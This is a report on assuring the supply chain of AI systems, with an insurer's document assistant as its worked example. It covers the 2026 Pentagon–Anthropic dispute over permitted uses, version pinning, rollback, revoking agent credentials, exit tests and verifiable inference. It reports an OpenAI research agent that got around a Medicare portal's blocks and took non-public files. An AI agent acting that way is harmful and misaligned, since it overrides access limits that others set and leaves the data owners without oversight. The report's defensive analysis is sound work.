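The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (October 2025), written for buying cloud services for EU institutions, focuses more on who owns and governs the supplier. The supply chain has the largest weight of its eight objectives, at 20%. Its five assurance levels range from 0, where parties outside the EU have exclusive control of the service, to 4, where the EU has complete control and there are no critical dependencies outside the EU.

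The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted a third criterion in January 2026. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The aim was to stop suppliers, including American ones, from forbidding lawful uses.

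Applying the three criteria to the same product would produce different results. Suppose a European firm runs the document assistant in Frankfurt on an American company's cloud. The product would score lower under the Commission's framework because the cloud company is subject to American law. A Chinese evaluator would ask whether either company can take the letters or change the assistant without permission. The American clause covers neither point and would matter only if the contract forbade something lawful. An insurer worried about export controls needs the European criterion, but the Chinese one is more useful for most everyday problems with a supplier.

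### Seven powers

A contract that promises the insurer "control" is too vague, because a supplier can grant one power and keep another. The powers also depend on how the consumer gets the model:

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the consumer's machines | Model inside a bought application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The supplier sets a usage policy and can enforce it with filters | The licence sets limits, but nobody enforces them remotely | The application firm's terms apply, along with any its model supplier passes on |
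| Version | The consumer chooses among versions the supplier still runs | The consumer can keep any version it has stored | The firm chooses, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Configuration | The consumer controls its prompts and some settings | The consumer controls everything, including further training | The consumer controls the settings that the firm offers |
| Data | The consumer decides what to send, and the supplier holds the copies | Data can stay on the consumer's machines | Data passes to the firm and its suppliers |
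| Permissions of tools and agents | The consumer controls tools that run in its own software | The consumer controls them all | The firm builds the tools, and the consumer controls the accounts it lends them |
| Shutdown | Either side can stop the service | Only the consumer can stop it | The consumer can block access, but work may continue on the firm's servers |
| Exit | The consumer has to adapt and test another model | The consumer can leave at any time but has to find its own replacement | The consumer has to recover its records and replace the whole application |

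Organisations that build systems internally may have more oversight of the data and the model's logic, as Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre note. But a developer keeps some control over its model even when another organisation hosts it. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, it will refuse them on that organisation's machines too, unless someone retrains it.

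The insurer, in the last column, has the fewest powers. But the software firm runs an open-weight model, so it holds most of the powers in the middle column and can grant them to the insurer by contract.

### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

In 2026, a disagreement between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over permitted uses of Anthropic's Claude models reached two federal courts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the models since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but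 kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. No US company had publicly received such a designation before, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

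The department argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. A four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat and that the model might contain backdoors. The department also pointed to three events:

- In a negotiating meeting, by the department's account, Anthropic said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.
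- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.
- Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

The government maintained that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its opinions on AI safety.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The company said that once the department has a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In its lawsuits, Anthropic claimed that the government was punishing it for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond.

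On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the restrictions were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce them. By then, the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. As for the department's examples, the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had told the department that it had no objection to the operation. The law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

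On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

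The two courts looked at different kinds of control. The district court stressed that Anthropic could do nothing to a model after delivery. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court's majority held that training alone could constrain the department's operations. The majority has a point, because a refusal learned in training is part of the weights and remains when the supplier has no access. But developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so this reading seems to cover most of the models the department could buy instead. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic objects more broadly that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

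A buyer can also test a model for trained refusals before relying on it. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, and the district court noted that the government did not explain in its record why such tests would be insufficient. Tests cannot cover every situation in a war, whichever supplier made the model.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, an injunction blocks the first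 designation, while the second lets the department exclude Anthropic from its contracts. According to Mondaq's summary, contractors have to remove the products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The CDC's experience is the part of the dispute most relevant to the insurer. A filter built for the general public may refuse a claims letter about an assault, a poisoning or a suicide. The insurer can include 100 such letters in its acceptance test and reject any version of the assistant that refuses one. It should also get a complete list of forbidden uses before signing, and require its consent for any addition.

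### Pinning a version and going back to it

Version pinning fixes a product to one identified version, so that it does not change without the consumer's consent. For the assistant, it works as follows:

1. The software firm takes the exact identifier of each model from the inventory. If a hosted model is listed under a general name that moves to the newest release, the firm replaces it with the name of one dated version.
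2. It writes these identifiers into a release file, together with the system prompt, the settings, the search index and the library versions. "Release 4.2" then refers to one combination of parts.
3. When a server starts, the firm's software compares what it has loaded with the release file and refuses to run if anything differs. It also records the release number beside every answer.
4. The firm notes how long its suppliers will keep each part available, and begins to test a successor well before the earliest of those dates.
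5. The insurer approves each new release number before its staff receive it.

Pinning a version keeps everything in the model file unchanged when the firm runs the model on its own servers. With a hosted model, pinning keeps the name and usually the weights the same, but the host can still change the software around them. The contract also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which a strict pin would delay.

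Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a new one has gone into use. The firm has to prepare for it before the release:

1. It keeps the whole previous release ready to run, including the old search index.
2. It checks that the old release can read any records the new one creates.
3. The firm and the insurer agree what will trigger a rollback, for example a significant fall in the paired test, and who at the insurer may order one at night.
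4. When that person gives the order, the firm sends all questions to the old release and runs a short set of test questions.
5. The insurer finds the answers that the faulty release gave and reviews the claims they affected.

The last step, correcting the wrong answers a faulty release has already given, is easy to forget. Suppose an insurer's 200 claims handlers each ask 30 questions a day, and a new release gives three more wrong answers per 100 than the old one. If the insurer notices after five working days, the release has given 30,000 answers, including about 900 extra errors. Rollback prevents further errors but does not correct those 900. If the log records the release number and policy type for each answer, and the fault affects only marine policies, which make up a tenth of the claims, the insurer has to review about 3,000 answers instead of 30,000.

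The insurer can require the firm to complete a rollback within 30 minutes of the order, and can test this twice a year on a quiet afternoon. If the firm fails, it cannot release another version until it passes.

### Stopping an assistant that can act

The insurer can stop an assistant that only answers questions by blocking its web address. Blocking the address is not enough if the assistant becomes an agent, a program that takes actions through other software. An agent that can open claims files and prepare payments may have jobs waiting on the firm's servers, and those jobs will continue after all the claims handlers have logged out.

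The insurer can still control the agent through its credentials, the digital keys with which it gets into other systems. They have to be revocable:

1. The insurer gives the agent its own account. If the agent used an employee's login, the insurer could not block one without the other.
2. The insurer's login service issues the agent a token, a temporary key that allows only certain actions. It might allow the agent to read one claim and draft a payment, but not to send money.
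3. The claims and payment systems check with the login service at every action that the token is still valid.
4. To stop the agent, the insurer disables the account and cancels its tokens. It then looks for unfinished work, such as a payment that is ready to send.

Many systems skip the check in step 3 because it takes time. They verify only the token's signature and expiry time, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If tokens last 15 minutes and the agent performs 20 actions a minute, it can perform up to 300 more actions after the insurer has tried to stop it. The insurer should run a drill to revoke access mid-task and measure how long actions continue to succeed. It might accept a 60-second delay for reading files but none for payments.

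The software that handles tokens can also fail. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre cite a 2025 incident in which attackers could run their own code on developers' machines through a widely used package for OAuth, a common system for granting programs such limited access.

Revoking credentials does not stop an agent that can get in without them. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public files, without an account or password, from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency that runs the portal was not using the agent as a customer and could not switch it off, and it learned of the breach only when OpenAI emailed it 83 days later. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose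 and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent had gone around the portal's blocks and that government systems had not detected it, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

### Testing the exit

Federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products at short notice in early 2026, and the court record shows how much their positions differed. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is better done before such an order. The Department of Defense gave its own units 180 days to remove the products, although it had called the risk unacceptable. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the department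 required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

An exit test shows in advance whether a consumer can leave its supplier and how long this would take. It goes further than an exercise in which the software firm replaces its own model, because here the insurer has to manage without the firm:

1. The insurer asks the firm for everything it would be entitled to on leaving, such as its documents, its staff's corrections, the logs and the settings, in formats that other software can read.
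2. It gives this export to a team or another supplier that has no access to the assistant and asks them to set up a working replacement.
3. It runs the 400 acceptance cases on the replacement, and a group of claims handlers uses it for a day.
4. During that day, it blocks all connections between the firm and its own systems. If another program stops working, the insurer has found a dependency that was missing from its inventory.
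5. It records the time, the cost and everything that was missing from the export.

The fine-tuned weights are likely to be missing from the export. The firm will probably want to keep a model it also sells to others, even if it trained that model on the insurer's documents. The insurer should at least get back its questions with their corrected answers, so that another supplier can fine-tune on them. A suitable threshold is that the replacement passes the acceptance test within 60 days. If the replacement fails because the export was incomplete, the firm supplies the missing records and pays for a second attempt.

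A complete test is expensive, so the insurer could do one before it renews the contract and only check the export in other years. A test also relies on the supplier's cooperation, which the insurer may not get in a real exit, so it should keep its own copy of the latest export.

### What suppliers need to control

A consumer that took every power in the table for itself would be less safe, because the software firm must be able to repair a security hole, suspend an account being used to copy its model and withdraw a version that gives dangerous answers. A hosted supplier can do these things quickly because all requests pass through its servers. It can revoke a customer's API key within minutes, or send everyone's requests to a corrected version.

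A supplier that has delivered a model to its customer's machines needs the customer's cooperation to replace or withdraw it. Anthropic told the California court that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, and that it has to train a new model to replace the old one. If Anthropic found a serious fault in a model on the Department of Defense's systems, it could send a warning and a replacement, but only the department and its contractors could install the replacement. Anthropic cited its inability to interfere in its defence, but this also prevents it from recalling a faulty model on its own.

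For models under contract, a recall can follow the practice for cars or medicines. The supplier identifies the faulty release by its hash, tells every consumer on its list what is wrong and what to use in the meantime, and provides a corrected version. Each consumer then confirms that it has removed the faulty one. The software firm might have to send its warning within 24 hours of confirming a fault, and the insurer might have to confirm removal within five working days. If the firm wants to suspend the service for any other reason, it should have to give the reason in writing and suspend only the account concerned. Otherwise it could use the same power to pressure the insurer in a dispute over fees.

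A developer cannot recall published weights in this way, because each download is a complete copy that works without contacting the developer. The developer could publish the model with a program that checks for permission before it starts, but the weights are only numbers, and anyone can load them with a program that lacks the check. Deleting the original page prevents new downloads there but leaves existing copies, mirrors on other sites and models fine-tuned from the original. Withdrawing the licence, where its terms allow this, affects only people who obey it.

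Asking users to delete a model would leave many copies even if most of them agreed. If 10,000 people had downloaded it and 95% deleted it, the remaining 500 could each publish it again. The developer also usually doesn't have users' addresses, because a public licence does not require them to register.

This prevents the software firm from losing its base model because of someone else's decision, but it also means that nobody has to tell the firm about a fault. CIIPA's *Security capability requirements for the supply chain of critical information infrastructure* (2025) concludes more generally that, because no contract binds the makers of outside components, the organisation that uses them has to manage how it obtains, uses, updates and monitors them. The insurer can therefore require the firm to check every week whether the developer of its base model has withdrawn a release or announced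 a fault, and to report any such notice within two working days.

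## Where the requirements conflict and how to choose

If a consumer demands the maximum on every property, some of its demands will conflict. The insurer wants a second model supplier in case the first fails, but it also wants as few companies as possible to see its claims letters. It wants to keep a tested version of the document assistant unchanged, but it also wants any security holes in it fixed.

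### Visibility against confidentiality

When the software firm discloses more about the assistant, the insurer can check more of it, but competitors and attackers also have more to use. Both the insurer's scanner and an intruder can use a list of exact library versions to find known vulnerabilities. The system prompt would show the insurer which claims the assistant avoids, but it would also save a rival months of work.

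Tiered disclosure reduces the loss by giving each recipient only what it needs:

| Recipient | What the software firm discloses | Cost of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Model name and version, licences, known limitations | None |
| Customers, under a confidentiality clause | Full bill of materials, sub-processors, test results | Attackers learn which library versions to study |
| An assessor whom both sides accept, on the firm's premises | System prompt, training records, weights | A competitor can copy the product |
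| Nobody | Signing keys, other customers' letters | Outsiders can sign as the firm or read the letters |

The customer tier offers little privacy when a firm has many customers. If the firm has 500 customers and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. The firm should therefore give customers only information it could accept becoming public.

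An assessor can inspect the weights without publishing them, but sees only the copy the firm provides. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that users need to know whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version for which the results no longer hold. Attestation by protected hardware can establish this fairly cheaply if the insurer trusts the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine.

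A zero-knowledge proof does not require that trust. It is a mathematical certificate that lets anyone confirm a statement without learning the secrets behind it. The statement here would be that the model with a certain fingerprint produced this answer to this question. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks, which for the assistant would fit together as follows:

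1. The firm converts its model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies from run to run. It publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. When the model answers a question, the firm's proving software records every intermediate result.
3. The software proves that these results follow from the question and the committed weights. Most of the work in a language model is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck verifies a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round the software commits itself to a polynomial before it learns at which random point the checker will test it. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so with a billion possible points, a false one passes with a chance of at most three in a billion.
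4. For steps that are not sums, the software proves that each input and output appear together in a table fixed in advance. Random masks hide the weights throughout.
5. The insurer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer.

The proving software has to process every intermediate result, using arithmetic that makes little use of the fastest parts of an AI chip, so proving an answer takes much longer than generating it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives performance figures for a system that Anthropic and its collaborators released in November. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reported the same month on a system that proves longer texts but is not zero-knowledge. The table compares both with zkLLM, an earlier system included in Xia and colleagues' survey. The developers measured their own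 systems on different hardware, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Hides the weights | Proving speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Yes | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Yes | About 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
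| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters | No | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |

Proving time has fallen quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) relays Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for an earlier system, VerInf, to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. FlashProve's rate works out to about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it proves many requests together. Proving still takes about 72 times as much accelerator compute as serving the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Checking one proof takes 17 seconds.

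FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token, and it handles at most 1,024 tokens. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text by default, but an optional mode covers a whole reply to a looser standard.

Each of the assistant's questions includes about 20,000 tokens of policies and letters, more than either system has handled in a single proof. Suppose the firm sent only the relevant pages, cutting each question to 4,096 tokens, and used a model about the size of Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per proof. Proving all 6,000 answers the insurer's staff receive each day would cost $384 and take 154 hours of accelerator time. Confidentiality is a larger problem than cost, because about 20,000 of these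 proofs would reveal the fine-tuned model's weights, and the firm would produce that many in less than four days.

Proving only a random sample of answers reduces both the cost of the proofs and the risk that they reveal the weights. After receiving the day's answers, the insurer picks 60 at random and asks the firm to prove them, so the firm cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. The proofs cost $3.84 a day, and it would take more than 300 working days to reach 20,000 of them. If only the assessor receives the proofs, nobody else can use them to work out the weights. If the firm secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, there would be a 45% chance that a day's sample included at least one of those answers, and a 95% chance over a five-day week.

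Sampling steps within each answer is less effective against small changes. In an experiment with a small model, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proved five randomly chosen steps out of 45, which took 22% of the work of a full proof. The five would include a single altered step only 11% of the time, although a complete change of model would be easy to catch because it would affect nearly every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the time for a proof to milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on the same 7-billion-parameter model, by revealing a few of the recorded values. Each proof then contains some of the model's weights, so integrity again conflicts with confidentiality.

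A proof also reduces reliability, because the firm must serve the whole-number version of its model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token was the same in that version and the original at 86.3% of positions. The effect on finished tasks may be smaller, since two other models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The insurer would have to run its acceptance test on the whole-number version. Even a valid proof would not show that an answer is right. For now, proofs suit an occasional audit better than daily use.

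### Integrity against availability

A server that refuses any model without a valid signature will also refuse a genuine one if somebody forgot the signature file or renewed a certificate incorrectly. Suppose a firm has 50 servers that each load a model once a day, and the check wrongly rejects it once in 1,000 loads. The firm would have about 18 false refusals a year, and perhaps no attack in a decade. After that many false alarms, its staff may be tempted to switch the check off.

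Operators of power grids and water systems are less able to tolerate such failures. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure and found that security research often neglects the conditions these operators work under, such as continuous operation, few opportunities for testing and low tolerance for false alarms. They suggest judging a defence by how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour after it starts, rather than by detection accuracy alone. They also observe that general principles often leave out how operators should quarantine a model or roll back a change while the service keeps running.

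An urgent patch raises the same conflict. If attackers are already using a hole in a library and the maintainer publishes an unsigned fix, refusing the fix leaves the hole open, while accepting it may let in an attacker's code. The firm can reduce the loss by agreeing a procedure beforehand:

1. Each server keeps the last verified release and returns to it when a new one fails the check, so a refusal does not stop the service.
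2. The servers verify signatures from files stored beside the model, and do not need to reach an outside signing service.
3. The firm tries an unsigned patch on an isolated machine that holds no claims letters and cannot connect to the internet.
4. Two named people may approve the patch for 72 hours. By then the firm must have a signed version or have built the patch from source code it has reviewed.
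5. If they do not approve it, the firm switches off the vulnerable function and leaves the rest running.

How strict the check should be depends on which loss the consumer can undo. The insurer allows no exceptions for the key to its claims letters, even for urgent repairs, because it cannot take back a leaked letter. An outage of the assistant is temporary, and staff can read policies by hand until it ends. A hospital that needed an AI system to keep its power on might reasonably allow exceptions for urgent repairs.

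### Controllability against reliability and integrity

A pinned version is predictable but becomes outdated. Researchers find vulnerabilities in its libraries, the insurer introduces policy wordings that the model was not trained on, and the supplier's staff forget how the old release works. An extreme example is the unsupported devices described by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which remain active in critical systems without security updates.

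Waiting also makes the eventual change harder to test. Suppose the insurer skips several releases, and the share of cases that only one of the two versions gets right rises from 5% to 20%. Its paired test then needs about four times as many cases. If the new version fails, the insurer won't know which of the changes since the old version caused the failure.

The insurer can pin some parts more firmly than others. The model, system prompt and search index determine most of what the assistant answers, so they change only with the insurer's consent. The firm may patch libraries and the operating system without consent after a short regression test, but tells the insurer within a day. It holds library updates for a week in case a release is compromised, unless they fix a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. Each pin expires after six months unless the insurer renews it, so someone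 has to decide whether the old version is still good enough.

### Availability against confidentiality

A service with two interchangeable suppliers stops only when both fail, but a secret leaks when either of them leaks it. Suppose that each supplier has a 2% chance per year of exposing the insurer's letters, independently of the others. The downtime figures are those calculated earlier for suppliers with 99.5% uptime that share a tenth of their failures:

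| Suppliers that hold the letters | Downtime per year | Chance of a leak per year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8 hours | 2.0% |
| Two | 4.6 hours | 4.0% |
| Three | 4.4 hours | 5.9% |

Adding a second supplier avoids 39 hours of downtime but adds two percentage points of risk, a trade-off many consumers would accept. A third supplier adds nearly as much risk but avoids only about 11 more minutes of downtime.

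The insurer can get most of the benefit with less exposure if it sends the spare supplier no real letters until the first supplier fails. It still has to test the spare every day, but it can do so with questions about invented letters. An open-weight model on the insurer's own machines is a better spare in this respect, because it adds no new company. Sherman recommends "know your supplier" checks, which confirm that everyone who provides or handles an organisation's AI data has suitable protections. Each supplier adds more checking, which is another reason to stop at two.

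### Supplier control against consumer control

A supplier whose model runs on its customers' machines may want a remote off switch to stop a stolen copy or a version that gives dangerous answers. But the supplier could also use the switch by mistake, or to pressure a customer in a dispute over fees, and an intruder who gained access to it could shut down every customer's model at once.

A lease reduces the danger to the customer. The model runs only while it has a valid permit, and every day the supplier issues a new permit that lasts 90 days. If the supplier stops renewing, the customer can keep using the model for at least 89 days. The insurer's exit test allows 60 days to set up a replacement, so a 30-day lease would run out halfway through. The disadvantage for the supplier is that a thief could also use a stolen copy for up to 90 days.

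The lease is too slow to deal with a dangerous fault, so the supplier warns the customer, who then switches the model off. The contract can make the customer liable for harm if it doesn't do this within a day. The lease also needs protected hardware to prevent anyone from loading the weights without a permit.

### Which conflicts are real

Some of these conflicts would disappear with better tools. If every publisher signed its patches and signature checks never failed by mistake, a server would rarely refuse anything but an attack. Much of the conflict between visibility and confidentiality would also disappear if proofs took little computation and covered long texts. A consumer should treat its compromises on these points as temporary and review them every year or so.

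Other conflicts come from bargaining power. A supplier that withholds its list of sub-processors is usually not protecting a trade secret, and one that retires a model with 15 days' notice could often keep it running longer if paid to. The insurer can pay more, choose another supplier, or join other insurers in making the same demand, but technology will not help. When a supplier says security prevents it from agreeing to a term, the insurer can ask whether any other customer has that term.

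The dispute over the off switch would remain even with perfect tools and equal partners, because if the two sides disagree about stopping the product, only one can prevail. The conflict over pinning would remain too, because a release cannot both stay unchanged and receive a fix. Extra suppliers add risk as long as they have to read the letters to process them. Some techniques let suppliers process data they cannot read, by encrypting it or splitting it among several companies, but they slow the work considerably.

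These techniques also show that properties can support each other. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes ways for a client to use the mechanisms that hide its data to check the result with little overhead, so a consumer that adopts them for confidentiality also gets some integrity. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that suppliers have a reason to adopt verifiable answers too, because they help detect insiders who tamper with a model in service. Keeping a verified copy of the weights on its own disks improves the consumer's availability and control, and lets it check later downloads against that copy. Thapa and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, isolation, rollback and human approval for AI in critical infrastructure. These measures limit what a backdoor can do and make the system easier to stop.

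### Three delivery forms compared

The form in which a consumer gets a model settles many of these compromises before negotiations begin. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre note that each way of adopting AI has its own balance of visibility, control and vulnerability. The ratings below are starting points for a consumer with ordinary technical skill and a standard contract:

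| Property | Hosted model | Self-hosted open-weight model | Model embedded in a bought application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Weak: the consumer has no file to hash and must rely on tests or the host's word | Good for files, which the consumer can compare with the developer's; weak for planted behaviour | Weak: only the application firm can check the files |
| Availability | Fair: the host has spare machines and specialists, but can retire the model | Fair: nobody can withdraw the copy, but the consumer must repair its own servers | Fair to weak: the application stops if the firm or an essential supplier fails |
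| Confidentiality | Fair: questions leave the consumer's premises, usually for one main recipient | Good: data can stay inside, if the consumer secures its own machines | Weak: data may pass through the firm to several sub-processors |
| Controllability | Fair: the consumer can choose among the versions still on offer | Good: the consumer decides on every change, but may receive no fault warnings | Weak: the firm decides when to update and what customers can set |
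| Reliability | Fair: experts run the model, but may change how they serve it without notice | Fair: behaviour stays stable, but the consumer has to find and fix faults itself | Good: the firm has adapted the product to one task and can promise a test result |
| Visibility | Weak: the training data, software and hardware are behind an API | Fair: the consumer has the weights and settings, but rarely the training data | Weak: the firm may not even name the model |

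Self-hosting is rated best in the table on the assumption that the consumer can do the work it requires. An insurer with no one to patch its servers at night may be safer with a careful host. The application gets the lowest ratings on most properties, but a contract can improve it more than the other forms, because the software firm has more reason to change its terms for one customer than a host with millions of them.

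### Minimums before totals

Many buyers score each offer on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and choose the highest total. Suppose the insurer has three offers and scores each out of 10:

| Property | Minimum | Offer A | Offer B | Offer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Availability | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Confidentiality | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Controllability | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
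| Reliability | 6 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Visibility | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | | 46 | 42 | 40 |

Offer A has the highest total score, although its supplier uses the insurer's letters to train models for other customers. Adding up the scores lets a high score on any requirement offset a low score on another, but excellent uptime does not help a claimant whose medical history has leaked.

A heavier weight for confidentiality does not reliably solve this. If its weight is w and the other five properties share the rest equally, A still beats B whenever

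2w + 8.8(1 − w) > 8w + 6.8(1 − w), so w < 0.25

The insurer would have to give confidentiality more than a quarter of the total weight for B to tie with A. If A scored even better on another requirement, it would lead again.

The insurer should therefore set a minimum for each property before it sees the offers, and reject any offer that falls below one. China's controllability evaluation applies this rule by giving a product zero overall if it fails a priority item. Each minimum should be a requirement that can be checked against evidence, such as "trains no model on claims letters", because people can disagree about whether an offer deserves a 6 out of 10. The minimums should also depend on what the product will be used for. If the same insurer wanted an assistant to edit published brochures, it could require almost no confidentiality, and A would be a sensible choice.

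Too many strict minimums can leave little or nothing to buy. If each of the six minimums independently excludes 30% of offers, only about 12% (0.7^6) will pass all of them. The insurer should set each minimum at the level below which it would refuse the product at any price, and treat anything above that level as a preference.

If no offer passes, the insurer can narrow the task, for example by keeping medical letters out of the assistant, or add its own safeguard, and then assess the offers again. It can also decide not to buy. If it lowers a minimum requirement instead, a named manager should sign the decision and give a reason and an end date, because a team that has spent months on a purchase will be tempted to conclude that the failed requirement was never important.

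Only B and C remain, and the insurer can compare them on price and on the differences that matter to its staff. B protects the letters better and leaves the insurer more control, while C makes fewer mistakes. Suppose C gives two fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. At 6,000 questions a day, that is 120 fewer errors a day, and the insurer can estimate what it would cost to find and correct them. It can then weigh this saving against the cost of C's weaker terms, such as a longer and more expensive exit. A weighted total does less harm at this stage because both offers are acceptable, but each score is a judgement that could easily be off by one, so the two-point gap between B and C is too small to settle the choice.

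## Contracts, standards and laws that oblige suppliers to give evidence

The insurer can set a minimum for each property, but a supplier has no general duty to prove that it meets those minimums. Suppliers hand over test results, training records and lists of their own suppliers when a contract or a law requires it, or when they expect to lose the sale if they don't.

### Why asking is often not enough

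A small customer of a large supplier usually has to accept standard terms. If the software firm pays its cloud provider $5,000 a month, two days of a lawyer's time on a special clause could cost the provider several months' profit on the account, and its engineers would then have to remember one customer's exception among thousands. Large customers can fail to get the terms they want too. Even the US Department of Defense could not get Anthropic to accept its clause on permitted uses. The insurer has more influence over the software firm, for which $20,000 a month may be an important account, and it has the most influence before it signs the contract.

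A company may have no contract with suppliers further up the chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that builds a product on another firm's general assistant, which in turn uses a third firm's model. The company has a contract with the assistant's maker but may have none with the model's developer, and may not know who the developer is. If the assistant is an agent that searches the web, it connects to some of its suppliers only while running. The operator of a search engine that answers such a query cannot tell that somebody's job application depends on the result.

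Evidence can also be inaccessible because of where it is stored. Schnurr notes that when a product calls a model through an API, the product's maker typically cannot access the logs on the model's side.

### Clauses that carry the six properties

Eight clauses cover most of the evidence a consumer needs. A careless wording of any of them lets the supplier comply without telling the insurer anything useful:

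| Clause | Properties | What the supplier should provide | How it could comply and provide nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Visibility, integrity | The list before signing, and a new one with every release | It sends one list at signing and never updates it |
| Notice of changes | Reliability, controllability | The old and new versions, before the change | It posts a notice on its blog on the day |
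| Incident notice | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | What happened, and which data or releases it affected | It waits until its own investigation has confirmed a breach |
| Audit | All six | Access to files, settings and logs for an assessor | It sends a certificate |
| Data use | Confidentiality | Permitted uses, storage places, deletion times, sub-processors | It trains no model on the letters, but its search service does |
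| Service levels | Availability, reliability | Results of agreed test questions | It counts the hours when its servers reply, whatever the reply |
| Exit help | Controllability, availability | A complete export, and staff time to explain it | It exports the records as scanned pages |
| Flow-down | All six | Matching terms in its own supply contracts | It promises to choose "reputable" suppliers |

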